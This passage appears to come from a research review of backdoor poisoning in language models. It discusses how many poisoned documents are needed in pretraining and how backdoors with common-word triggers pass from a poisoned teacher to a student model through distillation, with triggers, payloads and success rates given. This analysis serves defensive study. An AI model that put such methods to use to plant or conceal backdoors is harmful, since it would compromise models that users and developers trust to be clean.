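The payload didn't appear in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, although that number was enough for a gibberish backdoor at every size. Competition from clean text is unlikely to explain the failure for the rare string, because the researchers chose characters that don't occur in ordinary text. A fixed number of poisoned documents can therefore be too small for a harder behaviour even when no clean text contradicts the poison.

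This behaviour was harder to plant than gibberish because the agents had to produce one particular output, in a conversation format that the poisoned documents didn't use, after three stages of clean training. In the largest model at the full dose, the rare string worked on only 0.4% of prompts directly after pretraining, but on 13.1% after the first clean stage, which taught the model the format. So clean training doesn't always weaken a backdoor, and may even be necessary for it to show.

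The poisoned documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. However, 2,500 of them contain slightly more tokens in total than 250 of the gibberish documents, yet the highest success rate with 2,500 was 1.4%. The rate was zero on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real but very weak.

The positive results vary too much to locate a threshold. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but on 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 20.8% is more than twice the best result from the three main runs at that size, which had ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Chance differences between runs may account for much of this. The lower poisoning rate could also have contributed to the weak result at 4 billion parameters, and single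 runs aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Clean file paths could have weakened the backdoor at the lower doses. If one appeared every 10 million tokens, the 40-billion-token corpus would contain 4,000, more than the 2,500 poisoned documents that failed there. But the rare string barely worked with 2,500 poisoned documents either, so these failures don't show that clean paths blocked the backdoor.

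### When frequent trigger words strengthened a backdoor

De Muri and colleagues' results seem to contradict competition more directly, because their backdoors grew stronger when the trigger's words were more common in the training data. They studied distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each possible next token. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and a user distils it with ordinary, unpoisoned instructions.

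Researchers first distilled six models with existing backdoors, whose triggers rarely appeared in the instructions. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93%, but no student's exceeded 6%, because the students had almost no opportunity to learn how their teachers responded to the triggers.

De Muri and colleagues then used triggers that combined three common words, such as "following", "given" and "sentence". A student distilled on Alpaca now answered harmful requests 23.9% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it. When the payload was a switch to French, the rates were 62.8% and 1.9%.

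To test the effect of frequency, they removed all the instructions that contained any of the three words, then gradually put them back. The more they put back, the stronger the student's backdoor became. Instructions with exactly one of the words accounted for most of the effect, probably because there were so many of them. When they compared different sets of trigger words, the more frequent ones also tended to transfer better, though the pattern varied between datasets.

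These were not clean occurrences, because the backdoored teacher had written the text that followed the trigger words. A single trigger word was usually not enough to make the teacher produce the payload, but it made the payload slightly more probable. The student learned from those probabilities as well as from the teacher's text.

Suppose, for illustration, that after an instruction containing "sentence", the teacher has a 98% probability of starting its answer in English and a 2% probability of starting in French. The answer will usually be in English and look clean, but training the student to match the teacher's probabilities moves its probability of French towards 2%, and each of thousands of such instructions has this effect. If a person had written the same English answers, each would have moved the student's probability of French towards zero.

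A student trained only on the teacher's written answers could learn the same preference from the occasional French one. The user might notice those French answers and delete them, but someone who reads only the text can't see the probabilities behind an English answer.

Following earlier work on backdoors, De Muri and colleagues removed every clean example that contained any of the trigger words from the teacher's training data, to sharpen the contrast with the poisoned examples. They didn't test the effect of keeping those examples, but removing them left the teacher with no examples in which a single trigger word led to an ordinary answer. This probably helped each word shift the teacher's probabilities. A web corpus would contain millions of such examples for words as common as "following" and "given".
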